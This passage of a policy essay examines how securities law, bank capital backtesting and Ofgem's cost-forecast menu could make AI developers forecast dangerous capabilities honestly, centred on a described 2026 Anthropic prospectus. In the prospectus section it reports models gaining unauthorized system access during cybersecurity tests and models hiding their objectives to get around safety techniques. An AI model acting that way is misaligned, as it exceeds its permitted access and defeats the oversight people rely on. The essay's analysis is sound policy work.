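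Meanwhile, Exxon's leaders told the public that nobody could make such predictions. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not yet understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

The researchers could analyze only the internal documents that had become public, and those may not be typical of what Exxon's managers read. Two of the three researchers have also given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. Neither point weakens the main result much, because anyone can compare the old graphs with the temperature record.

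### Knowing about a danger and misleading investors

The study and the lawsuit concern different subjects, so the study doesn't show that Ostrager got the case wrong. The study covers predictions of global temperature that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, while New York sued over how Exxon described its carbon costs between 2013 and 2016. Ostrager said that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he wasn't absolving Exxon of responsibility for climate change.

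Even a securities case about the temperature predictions would have been difficult. Exxon's forecasts were about as good as those of academic and government scientists, who had published theirs, and five of the twelve documents containing Exxon's projections were published papers. This makes the company's public doubts look morally worse, since it had no excuse for them, but it helps the company against investors, who could have read the same predictions elsewhere. A court asks whether a misleading statement significantly changed the total information available to investors, which is harder to show when accurate predictions were already public.

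The same gap could appear in a case about AI. Suppose a developer's internal memo gives a 30% chance that its models will be able to shut down hospital networks by the end of next year, while its chief executive tells reporters that this capability is decades away. The memo would be excellent evidence that the company knew about the danger, which would help a hospital that sued for negligence. A shareholder suing under securities law would also have to show that the false reassurance mattered to the value of the shares. Patients harmed by a shutdown would have no claim under securities law unless they had bought or sold the company's shares.

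AI companies are more exposed than Exxon was in one respect, because their forecasts often concern the next one to three years and some of the companies have made those forecasts a central reason to invest in them. A judge could hardly call a date two years away too remote to matter to investors.

### Does liability make companies stop forecasting?

Economists have studied this question mainly with forecasts of earnings and sales. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examined 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies before and after the 1995 safe harbor took effect. Significantly more companies issued forecasts afterwards, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies that had been at greater risk of a lawsuit, which suggests that the safe harbor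 caused at least some of it.

The same study found no significant change in the forecasts' accuracy. That is encouraging, because companies might have become careless once investors found it harder to sue them. According to a press release on Newswise, the researchers used 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996, and the increase came mainly from long-range forecasts of good news and short-range forecasts of bad news. An AI company might well do the same, announcing breakthroughs years in advance and dangers only when they are close.

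The evidence is inconclusive. The study compares one year before the law with one year after it, in industries that were growing quickly anyway. An early report by SEC staff found that companies still seemed reluctant to disclose much more about the future than before.

Companies seem to disclose less after shareholders sue them. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied the companies involved in 827 class-action lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2005. After a lawsuit, these companies were less likely to issue earnings forecasts or hold earnings calls. When they did forecast, they looked less far ahead, used numbers less often and gave wider ranges, but their forecasts were about as accurate as before.

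Critics of AI liability fear this kind of decline, and it happened even though the safe harbor was in force throughout. Lowry (2009), commenting on the study, accepted that the decline was robust but questioned how much we can learn from it. One difficulty is that a company facing a lawsuit has usually just had bad news, which could itself make its managers cautious.

A later study used a neater method and found the opposite effect. In 1999, a federal appeals court made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring in nine western states, including California. *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (American Accounting Association, 2019) describes how Joel Houston and three colleagues matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies elsewhere. Before the ruling, the two groups forecast about equally often. Three years after it, the western companies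 averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. When the Supreme Court made the standard more uniform in 2007, the western companies became more likely to issue forecasts.

Less risk of a lawsuit led to fewer forecasts, probably because shareholders also sue companies for failing to warn them. A company that knows its profits are about to fall can protect itself by announcing this early. The threat of a suit for failing to warn therefore encourages companies to speak, although being sued over a statement encourages them to say less next time.

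AI companies probably would not react like the companies in Houston's study. A public company must publish its earnings every quarter, so a manager who hides bad news knows that everyone will see it within a few months. An AI company has no fixed date for revealing what its unreleased models can do, so silence about a dangerous ability could last much longer and do the company much less harm. This strengthens the case for compulsory forecasts, because liability alone could produce the retreat from disclosure that Rogers and Van Buskirk found without the openness that Houston's group found.

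### Exaggerated claims about AI

Regulators have already acted against companies for misleading investors about AI, but the best-known cases concern what a product could do at the time rather than forecasts. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 it settled, without a penalty, with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company whose system for taking drive-through orders needed far more human help than the company had disclosed.

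The government's accusations against Albert Saniger, who founded a shopping app called Nate and raised more than $42 million from investors, were more serious. In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC accused him of claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

These cases are much easier to prove than a case about a forecast, because an investigator can count how many orders the AI handled. Apple's shareholders filed a suit in June 2025 that is closer to the problem of capability forecasts. Apple had announced a much more capable version of its Siri assistant and then postponed it. The shareholders alleged that Apple had no working prototype when it made the announcement. They were trying to base their complaint on a fact Apple already knew rather than on a missed date, which is usually the best way to challenge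 a forecast. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges misleading statements, but the state is suing to protect the public, not investors.

### Honest about being unprepared

Securities law requires companies to be honest with investors, but it doesn't require them to be safe. An AI company would be disclosing its risks very well if it truthfully told investors that its next model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, that it has no safeguard against this, and that it intends to train the model anyway.

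The investors might even approve. In the example of the $100 billion company, the next model has a 5% chance of adding $400 billion to the company's value, so the shareholders' expected gain is $20 billion. Suppose the disaster, which has a 2% chance of happening, would bankrupt the company and do $500 billion of damage to other people. The shareholders' expected loss is only 0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. The expected damage to everyone else is 0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion. A law that measures importance by what matters to shareholders therefore leaves out most of the expected harm.

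Securities law's protection for honest mistakes is worth copying in AI safety legislation, but in the stricter form of California's good-faith exception, which also requires a statement to be reasonable. The federal safe harbor can protect a forecast that was sincere but unreasonable, and a developer that carelessly assumes a danger is far away can do as much damage as one that lies.

A safety law would need to change other parts of securities law. It should not excuse a forecast that the company disbelieves just because the forecast comes with good warnings. It should require a company to report promptly when it changes its mind about a forecast. It should also treat a misstatement as important if it could have affected a decision about safeguards, whether or not it could have affected the share price. Under that test, New York would not have needed to find an investor who had been misled.

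An agency that can inspect internal documents should enforce the law. Under the federal safe harbor, courts generally stop investors from demanding more documents while a company seeks judgment based on that defense. This protects companies from expensive, speculative document requests, but it would be a poor rule for finding out whether a developer has hidden a danger.

Even a well-designed liability rule would catch only large lies. Suppose a law requires work on a safeguard to begin when a developer sees a 10% chance of some dangerous ability within a year. The developer's staff give estimates between 5% and 20%, and the company reports 8%. Nobody could prove that it knew 8% was false. It would be much easier to prove a case against a company whose spending plans assume the ability will arrive years earlier than the company forecast. A legislature could reduce the temptation to report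 8% by making the required work increase gradually with the probability, so that a company would gain little by reporting a number just below 10%.

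## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus: the same predictions under legal liability

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a *prospectus*, the disclosure document that a company gives the SEC before it first sells shares to the public. Its leaders had been warning about its technology for years in essays and interviews, where misleading statements have few consequences. A misleading statement in a prospectus can cost billions of dollars, even if it was unintentional.

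### Why a first offering is stricter

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the full filing that includes the prospectus. Investors can sue if the filing contained an untrue statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, they don't have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, and the company can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful.

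The directors, the executives who sign and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable, but they can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 22 underwriters. Each had a reason to ask for the evidence behind Anthropic's claims, which matters because the SEC doesn't vouch for those claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the agency has not passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

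The safe harbor for forecasts doesn't apply here, because Congress excluded initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that investors have no record by which to judge a newcomer. A company that lists its risks well still has some protection under an older, court-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which a specific warning can keep a forecast from being misleading.

Suppose an investor buys 1,000 shares at the offering price of $83 and sells them for $60 after Anthropic admits that its prospectus was misleading. The loss is $23 a share. If Anthropic proves that $8 of the fall came from a slump in technology stocks, it owes 1,000 × $15 = $15,000. Damages per share can't exceed the offering price, and Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares in the offering, so it could owe at most about $93.5 billion.

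Investors have at most three years from the offering to sue, until November 2029. If Anthropic had made a forecast about 2031 in its prospectus, investors would need evidence against it well before then. The strict rules also cover only this offering. Anthropic now reports regularly to the SEC, so its later forecasts, for example on an earnings call, can qualify for the safe harbor.

### When an honest opinion misleads

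Most capability forecasts are opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained how Section 11 applies to opinions. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it for taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company doesn't have to report that one junior lawyer disagreed with the rest, because investors know that people weigh conflicting evidence when they form opinions.

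An AI company that writes "we expect progress to double" therefore needs some basis for the forecast. Investors would assume that the company had looked at its own data. If the forecast came from one engineer's hunch, or had only a 10% chance of coming true according to an internal study, the sentence could mislead them even if the chief executive believed it.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how a literally correct statement can give the wrong impression. The company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner recounts that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. Most readers would have imagined a number further below 2. Section 11 doesn't cover the risk report, which is a separate document, but a similar sentence in the prospectus would invite an *Omnicare* claim.

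### Risks that have already happened

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that its business could suffer if outsiders misused its users' data, but Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already misused it. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over the warning because it presented the misuse as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Other appeals courts have been more forgiving of such warnings, but Anthropic is based in San Francisco, which the Ninth Circuit covers.

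The Facebook case was about fraud, but Section 11 also raises the question of whether a warning was misleading. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have drafted the filing with this in mind. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes its warning that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A less careful company would have written only "may be circumvented", leaving out that it had already happened.

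Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case, a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

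### What Anthropic warned investors about

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. At 69,800 words, they are more than four times as long as Meta's were when it went public. SpaceX, an AI rival that listed in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk, which is at most about 15% of its filing, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. The difference doesn't prove that Anthropic is more worried, because every extra warning also protects it in court. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a prospectus yet.

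Much of this material is ordinary. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), for example, describes an open Federal Trade Commission inquiry. The passage most relevant to safeguard lead time describes a risk that would come with Anthropic's success. The company depends on building the best models, and it warned that their capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. It didn't say when this might happen.

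Anthropic was more detailed about AI improving AI. Its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that a misaligned model could therefore undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Together, these warnings mean Anthropic could come to depend more on its models for safety work while becoming less able to check them.

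The company has a strong commercial reason to take that risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. In June, Anthropic's staff had told the public that recursive self-improvement without adequate safeguards could make it much harder for humans to stay in control.

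### Three versions of one warning

Anthropic revised its account of its own research speed twice in fifteen days.

| Version | Can Anthropic spot an acceleration in time? | How close is its safety threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | It "may not identify" one until afterwards | No warning that it was about to be met |
| November 2 | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | It "may imminently" be met |
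| November 10 | Same admission | Met, based on expected progress |

The change in the middle column is what the Facebook decision encourages. On October 26 Anthropic described a failure as possible, and a week later it admitted that the failure had already happened. Its lawyers, the underwriters or the SEC's staff may have prompted the correction, but no public source explains it. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone would correct one sentence of a chief executive's essay with the same care.

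The threshold is more debatable. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and did not have access to the unredacted report.

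If Cotra is right, Anthropic warned on November 2 that something was imminent when it had already happened. But Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect on November 18, and by then Anthropic had announced that it had met the threshold. An investor could still object that the company based that announcement on expected rather than observed progress. That case would be difficult to win, since most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July.

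Even the final wording leaves out most of what a safety regulator would need. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and a regulator could address it by inspecting the forecasts in confidence.

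The warning about faster AI research didn't keep investors away, though many things affect a share price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. A day later, Anthropic (2026) increased the offering to 980 million shares and priced them at $83. It raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

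No investor appears to have sued over the prospectus by early December. Investors would have no Section 11 damages to claim while the shares trade above $83.

### What Anthropic's people say elsewhere

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, spoke publicly about extinction and said there was no plan for superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing humans in the next ten years at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The website The State of AI adds that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement, a caveat most headlines omitted.

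The same website says this was unlikely to be a publicity stunt, because no underwriter would want such a headline weeks before trying to sell the shares. That is a good reason to think Hubinger was sincere, but it doesn't show that his estimate is accurate.

The table compares these and other public statements with the filing.

| Subject | Outside the filing | In the filing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
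| Chance of catastrophe | Amodei: 10% to 25%. Hubinger: over 10% within a decade | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", with no odds given | Vaguer |
| Timing of danger | Amodei, in September: within 6 to 12 months, AI might lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet | AI might take harmful actions "independently and at scale", with no date | Vaguer |
| Safeguards falling behind | Amodei: slow down so that safety can catch up. Hubinger: no plan for superintelligence | Capabilities may outrun safety measures | About equal to Amodei, weaker than Hubinger |
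| AI speeding up AI research | In August: acceleration, but by less than a factor of 2 | By November 10: threshold met, based on expected progress | Stronger |
| Failures so far | In August: misalignment risk raised from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents | Unauthorized access by four models, and safeguards that people had already circumvented | About equal |

The filing makes its strongest statements about what has already happened and about a threshold that Anthropic had defined in advance. A duty triggered by forecasts needs probabilities and dates, and the filing is vaguest about those.

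*Omnicare* helps explain why the prospectus gives no probability. If Anthropic had written "we estimate a 15% chance of catastrophe", investors could reasonably assume that it had some method for reaching 15%. Amodei's range is a personal judgment about something that has never happened, so a cautious lawyer would rather omit the number than defend its basis in court.

### Does the filing play the danger down?

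Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. The key sentence says "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by others. It doesn't mention that the chief executive shares these concerns, let alone that he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% or more. A reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic might think only a few of its researchers were worried. His criticism of Anthropic's candor seems right.

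It would be hard to base a lawsuit on the omission of Amodei's estimate. The sentence in the prospectus is true, and the estimate was already public, so a court would probably find that leaving it out didn't significantly change the information available to investors.

A better argument would start from the rest of the sentence, where Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose these risks "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards". An investor might conclude that appropriate safeguards exist and that the company only has to use them. But Hubinger thinks nobody has a plan for superintelligence. As alignment lead, he is closer to the head of the legal department than to the junior lawyer in Kagan's example.

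But *Omnicare* requires courts to read a statement in context. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were incomplete and that capabilities might advance faster than them. It would face much greater legal risk if it had told investors that it knew how to control superintelligence.

Section 11 also does little to discourage a company from exaggerating a danger. If a frightening warning makes investors pay less for their shares, they have no loss to recover when the danger fails to appear. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has reason to mention every danger it can think of and to avoid numbers. This makes the length of Anthropic's warnings poor evidence of how worried it is about the dangers themselves.

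Faster AI research is different because it is both a danger and a selling point. If investors paid $83 partly because they expected progress to double, and Anthropic then revealed that its internal forecasts had never supported this, the share price could fall and investors could sue. Anthropic's announcement about its threshold is therefore better evidence of what it believes than its warning about extinction is.

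Investors could also never recover damages under Section 11 for extinction, since no investors or courts would remain. They could recover damages only if the truth about the risk became public beforehand and the share price fell.

### Do the warnings bind anyone?

The journalist Marcus Schuler makes a different and mostly correct criticism, that the filing's warnings don't bind anyone. If Anthropic's capabilities do outrun its safeguards, it won't have broken a promise to its shareholders, because it told them this might happen. Section 11 can only make the company describe a missing safeguard accurately, not build it. Announcing in the filing that it had met its own threshold didn't create a legal duty to act either.

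The warnings protect Anthropic against shareholder lawsuits, but could hurt it if an accident victim sued for negligence, because they show that the company foresaw the danger. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also apply to a prospectus.

Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who knew a safeguard was late and ignored the delay might breach this duty. But Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balancing requirement. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, that is about 24,100 shares. Courts also give directors a lot of freedom in how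 they balance these interests.

Pressure could also come from inside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, so it could in principle replace a board that ignored the warnings. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body. He expects the founders to largely run the company through a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

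Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote far more about the risks to investors than about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The second prospectus would be a natural place to require what Anthropic left out, such as the odds of reaching each dangerous capability, when it expects to reach it, and how long the matching safeguard will take. But investors can rely on the existing prospectus because they can sue over it. The public would need a regulator with similar power to enforce the second one, or it would have little more legal force than Amodei's essays.

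## Bank capital and energy networks: what firms do when their own forecasts set their burden

A regulator that could enforce a second prospectus would still have to get honest forecasts from companies that might gain from dishonest ones. Bank regulators have faced this problem since the 1990s, because large banks' forecasts of their own losses help determine how much capital they need. Britain's energy regulator tried a cleverer approach, offering a menu of rewards under which a company would earn the most by forecasting its costs honestly.

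### Capital that depends on a bank's own forecast

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses. Banks often want to hold less of it than regulators would like, partly because other people bear some of the cost when a bank fails.

In 1996, the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for their trading. The calculation used *value-at-risk*, a loss that the bank expects to exceed only 1% of the time over a set period. A bank needed capital of at least three times its ten-day value-at-risk, so reporting a lower value-at-risk immediately reduced its requirement.

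The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes how supervisors would check these forecasts. Every quarter, the bank compares its one-day forecasts for about the last 250 trading days with what it gained or lost. A day when the loss exceeds the forecast is an *exception*. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but there can easily be more or fewer by chance. The multiplier rises with the number of exceptions.

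| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

The Committee used three zones because no single cutoff works well. If supervisors rejected every model with seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject an accurate model only 1.4% of the time. But 37.5% of the time, they would accept a model that covers just 97% of days instead of 99%. In the yellow zone, a bank's multiplier therefore goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary cases, such as when a sudden market change causes many exceptions at once.

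### An honest bank and an optimistic one

Suppose two banks hold identical positions with a true ten-day value-at-risk of $100 million. The honest bank reports $100 million and needs $300 million of capital. The optimistic bank uses a model that covers losses on only 97% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a bell curve, its forecasts are 1.88 / 2.33, or about 81%, of what they should be. It reports $81 million and needs $242 million of capital, which is $58 million less than the honest bank needs, before anyone has tested its model.

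The table shows what happens after 250 days, using the Committee's probabilities and assuming that supervisors apply every increase.

| | Honest bank | Optimistic bank |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of exceptions | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Chance of green | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Chance of yellow | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Chance of red | Under 0.1% | 22.1% |
| Average multiplier after the test | 3.05 | 3.63 |
| Average capital required after the test | $305 million | $293 million |

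The test works well, since the optimistic bank leaves the green zone about seven times in eight, but the penalty is weak. Even after the test, the optimistic bank needs $12 million less capital on average than the honest one, and it has already had a year of cheaper funding. The Committee chose the increases to bring a poor model roughly back up to the 99% standard, so they remove most of the bank's advantage but don't add a fine.

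Supervisors can also forbid a bank from using its model, which is a more serious threat. The Basel Committee has since replaced the 1996 standard, but its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps backtesting and now applies it to individual trading desks.

### How banks shaded their forecasts

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Its method relies on the fact that a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, but its losses should still exceed that number on only one day in a hundred. If these exceptions are more frequent when a bank is short of capital, its forecasts have become too low, however risky its trades are.

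When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The researchers compared each bank with its own average and removed effects common to all banks in each quarter, so neither a permanently bad model nor the 2008 financial crisis alone can explain the result.

A struggling bank's model might also happen to get worse just as its capital runs low. Begley and colleagues tested this by comparing banks on either side of the line between green and yellow. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to be careful, because a fifth brings more scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank that has just crossed the line already bears much of that burden. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Some of that gap could still reflect worse models,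 but it seems too large for banks that differed by only one or two exceptions.

Banks probably overstated their risk from 2002 to 2006, when they averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, far below the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. From 2007 to 2009 they understated it, averaging 1.52. A regulator who had come to trust the banks' forecasts during the calm years would have been relying on them just when they were least reliable.

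Under the Basel II rules, introduced in the 2000s, a bank could base the capital it held against a loan on its own estimate of the borrower's *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, point out that these rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly.

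One study compared the estimates of 15 banks that held shares of the same large loans. Because the banks were judging the same borrower at the same time, honest disagreements should have been unrelated to how much capital each bank had. Instead, banks with less capital reported less risk. The difference reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, on which its capital requirement depends, by about a third. The bias was concentrated in loans to private companies, where a bank has more discretion over its estimate.

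*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses an even better comparison, from Germany. Supervisors there approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years two banks could each estimate the same firm's probability of default while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't. If banks had used actual default rates for the loans covered by their own models, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

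The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. Yet Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks simply lowered their existing estimates, which didn't change significantly when loans moved to the new rules. The worst underestimates were for loans that banks made after the reform. So the incentive seems to have affected how banks produced new estimates, which is harder to prove than a false number in a report. An AI developer's forecast could become biased in the same way, through many small choices about tests and assumptions, without anyone writing down a date they knew was wrong.

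### A floor under banks' models

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on an *output floor* that limits how much a bank can lower its required capital by using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine that requirement, can't be less than 72.5% of what the regulator's standard formulas would give. Countries have adopted the floor on different timetables.

Suppose the standard formulas require $10 billion of capital. A bank whose models imply $8 billion can hold $8 billion, but a bank whose models imply $6 billion has to hold the floor of $7.25 billion. The second bank gains nothing from an estimate below the floor. But the floor doesn't stop a bank from adjusting its models to lower its requirement from $9 billion to $8 billion, and it makes a bank with unusually safe assets hold more capital than it needs.

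Behn and colleagues doubt that making these rules more complex will help, and they argue in a research brief on their study that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. But the older rules had a serious flaw too. They put loans into broad categories with a flat capital charge for each, so a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a safe company as for a loan to a risky one. An AI law that gave every developer the same deadline would have a similar flaw, since it would ignore what each developer knows about its own models.

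### A menu for energy companies

Local electricity networks have no competitors, so Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, limits what they can charge. It sets a spending allowance for several years, and a company that spends less keeps part of the difference. This encourages companies to save money, but also to exaggerate their costs before Ofgem sets the allowance.

Ofgem's solution, first used in 2004, was the Information Quality Incentive. The Competition and Markets Authority's *British Gas Trading Limited* (2015), a ruling on an appeal against Ofgem, explains how it worked for electricity networks. A company's cost forecast affected its income in three ways:

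- Ofgem calculated the allowance by giving its own estimate of efficient costs a weight of 75% and the company's forecast a weight of 25%.
- A company with a lower forecast kept a larger share of any savings and paid a larger share of any overspending.
- A company with a low forecast received an upfront reward, and one with a high forecast paid an upfront penalty.

Suppose Ofgem estimates that a company will need to spend £100 million. The company expects to spend the same amount but submits a forecast of £130 million. Its allowance is 0.75 × £100 million + 0.25 × £130 million = £107.5 million. If it spends £100 million, it underspends by £7.5 million and keeps 45% of that, about £3.4 million. But it also pays an upfront penalty of £3.9 million, so it loses about £0.5 million overall. If it had forecast £100 million, it would have gained £1.7 million.

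The table shows the company's gain or loss for several forecasts, taken from Ofgem's menu. The second company's costs are genuinely higher.

| Forecast | Company that will spend £100 million | Company that will spend £120 million |
|---|---|---|
| £90 million | +£1.5 million | −£11.6 million |
| £100 million | **+£1.7 million** | −£10.3 million |
| £110 million | +£1.5 million | −£9.6 million |
| £120 million | +£0.7 million | **−£9.3 million** |
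| £130 million | −£0.6 million | −£9.6 million |

Each company does best with an honest forecast, even though the expensive company loses money whatever it says. Ofgem doesn't have to know which kind of company it has, because each one has a reason to reveal it. But small departures from the honest forecast cost little. Exaggerating by £10 million costs either company only £0.2 million or £0.3 million.

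### Why Ofgem dropped the menu

In the 2014 settlement, all five groups of companies on the menu forecast higher costs than Ofgem's benchmark, by between 3.8% and 13.4%. This doesn't prove they exaggerated, because Ofgem had based the benchmark on the cheaper companies' plans and then reduced it further. An honest forecast could easily have been above it.

The reductions left every company above the benchmark, so under the original menu none of them would have earned an upfront reward. Ofgem responded by making the menu more generous after the companies had submitted their plans, which cost customers about £290 million. British Gas, which supplies energy to households over these networks, appealed. It argued that a late change couldn't improve plans already written, and would lead companies to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would stop trusting the scheme if they lost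 the rewards they had expected. The Competition and Markets Authority accepted that some adjustment was justified, but found that Ofgem had rewarded more companies than its own reasoning supported.

Both sides had a point about trust. A menu only encourages honesty if companies believe that the regulator will stick to it.

In July 2018, Ofgem (2018) decided that the incentive did not "work in the way intended". Its slides for a workshop that September, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), give some of the reasons. Companies' forecasts had been systematically higher than what they now expected to spend, by more than 20% in at least one sector. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could come from real efficiency, since a company that finds a cheaper way to do the work also spends less than it forecast. But it suspected that some companies had exaggerated their forecasts.

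The penalty for exaggerating was weak. In one of Ofgem's examples, a gas network that spent £85 million would have lost only £0.3 million by forecasting £105 million. Ofgem considered a stronger menu that would have raised the loss to £2 million.

A company could also hope that its forecast would influence Ofgem's estimate, which relied partly on comparing companies' plans. If the exaggeration raised that estimate by £1 million, the company's allowance would rise by £750,000. A company that kept half of this would gain £375,000, more than the £300,000 it lost by exaggerating. Honesty is the best choice under the menu only if the regulator's benchmark doesn't depend on the company's forecast.

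The replacement gives less weight to costs that Ofgem can't check. According to *RIIO-ED2 framework decision*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, Ofgem proposed that the share of savings a company keeps should depend on how confident Ofgem is about the company's costs. In an example from the 2018 slides, Ofgem can check £600 million of a company's costs but not the other £400 million. The company keeps 50% of savings on the first part and nothing on the second, for a weighted average of 30%.

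Ofgem also introduced a Business Plan Incentive, which rewards or penalizes companies for the cost and quality of their plans. Its *RIIO 3 Final Determinations overview* (2025) shows that it was still using this approach in December 2025. The latest rewards and penalties were small, changing companies' returns on equity by at most 0.118 percentage points, according to Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*. Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested, so it still thinks they ask for too much.

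### The mathematics of an honest forecast

In 1976, the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed a Soviet bonus scheme in which factory managers helped set their own production targets. The scheme shows more clearly than Ofgem's menu how a regulator can choose which forecast is most profitable for a company.

Let *f* be the manager's forecast and *x* the actual output. The manager receives a fixed bonus *B*, plus *b* for each unit of the forecast. If output is higher than the forecast, the manager gets another *a* for each extra unit. If output is lower, the manager loses *c* for each missing unit.

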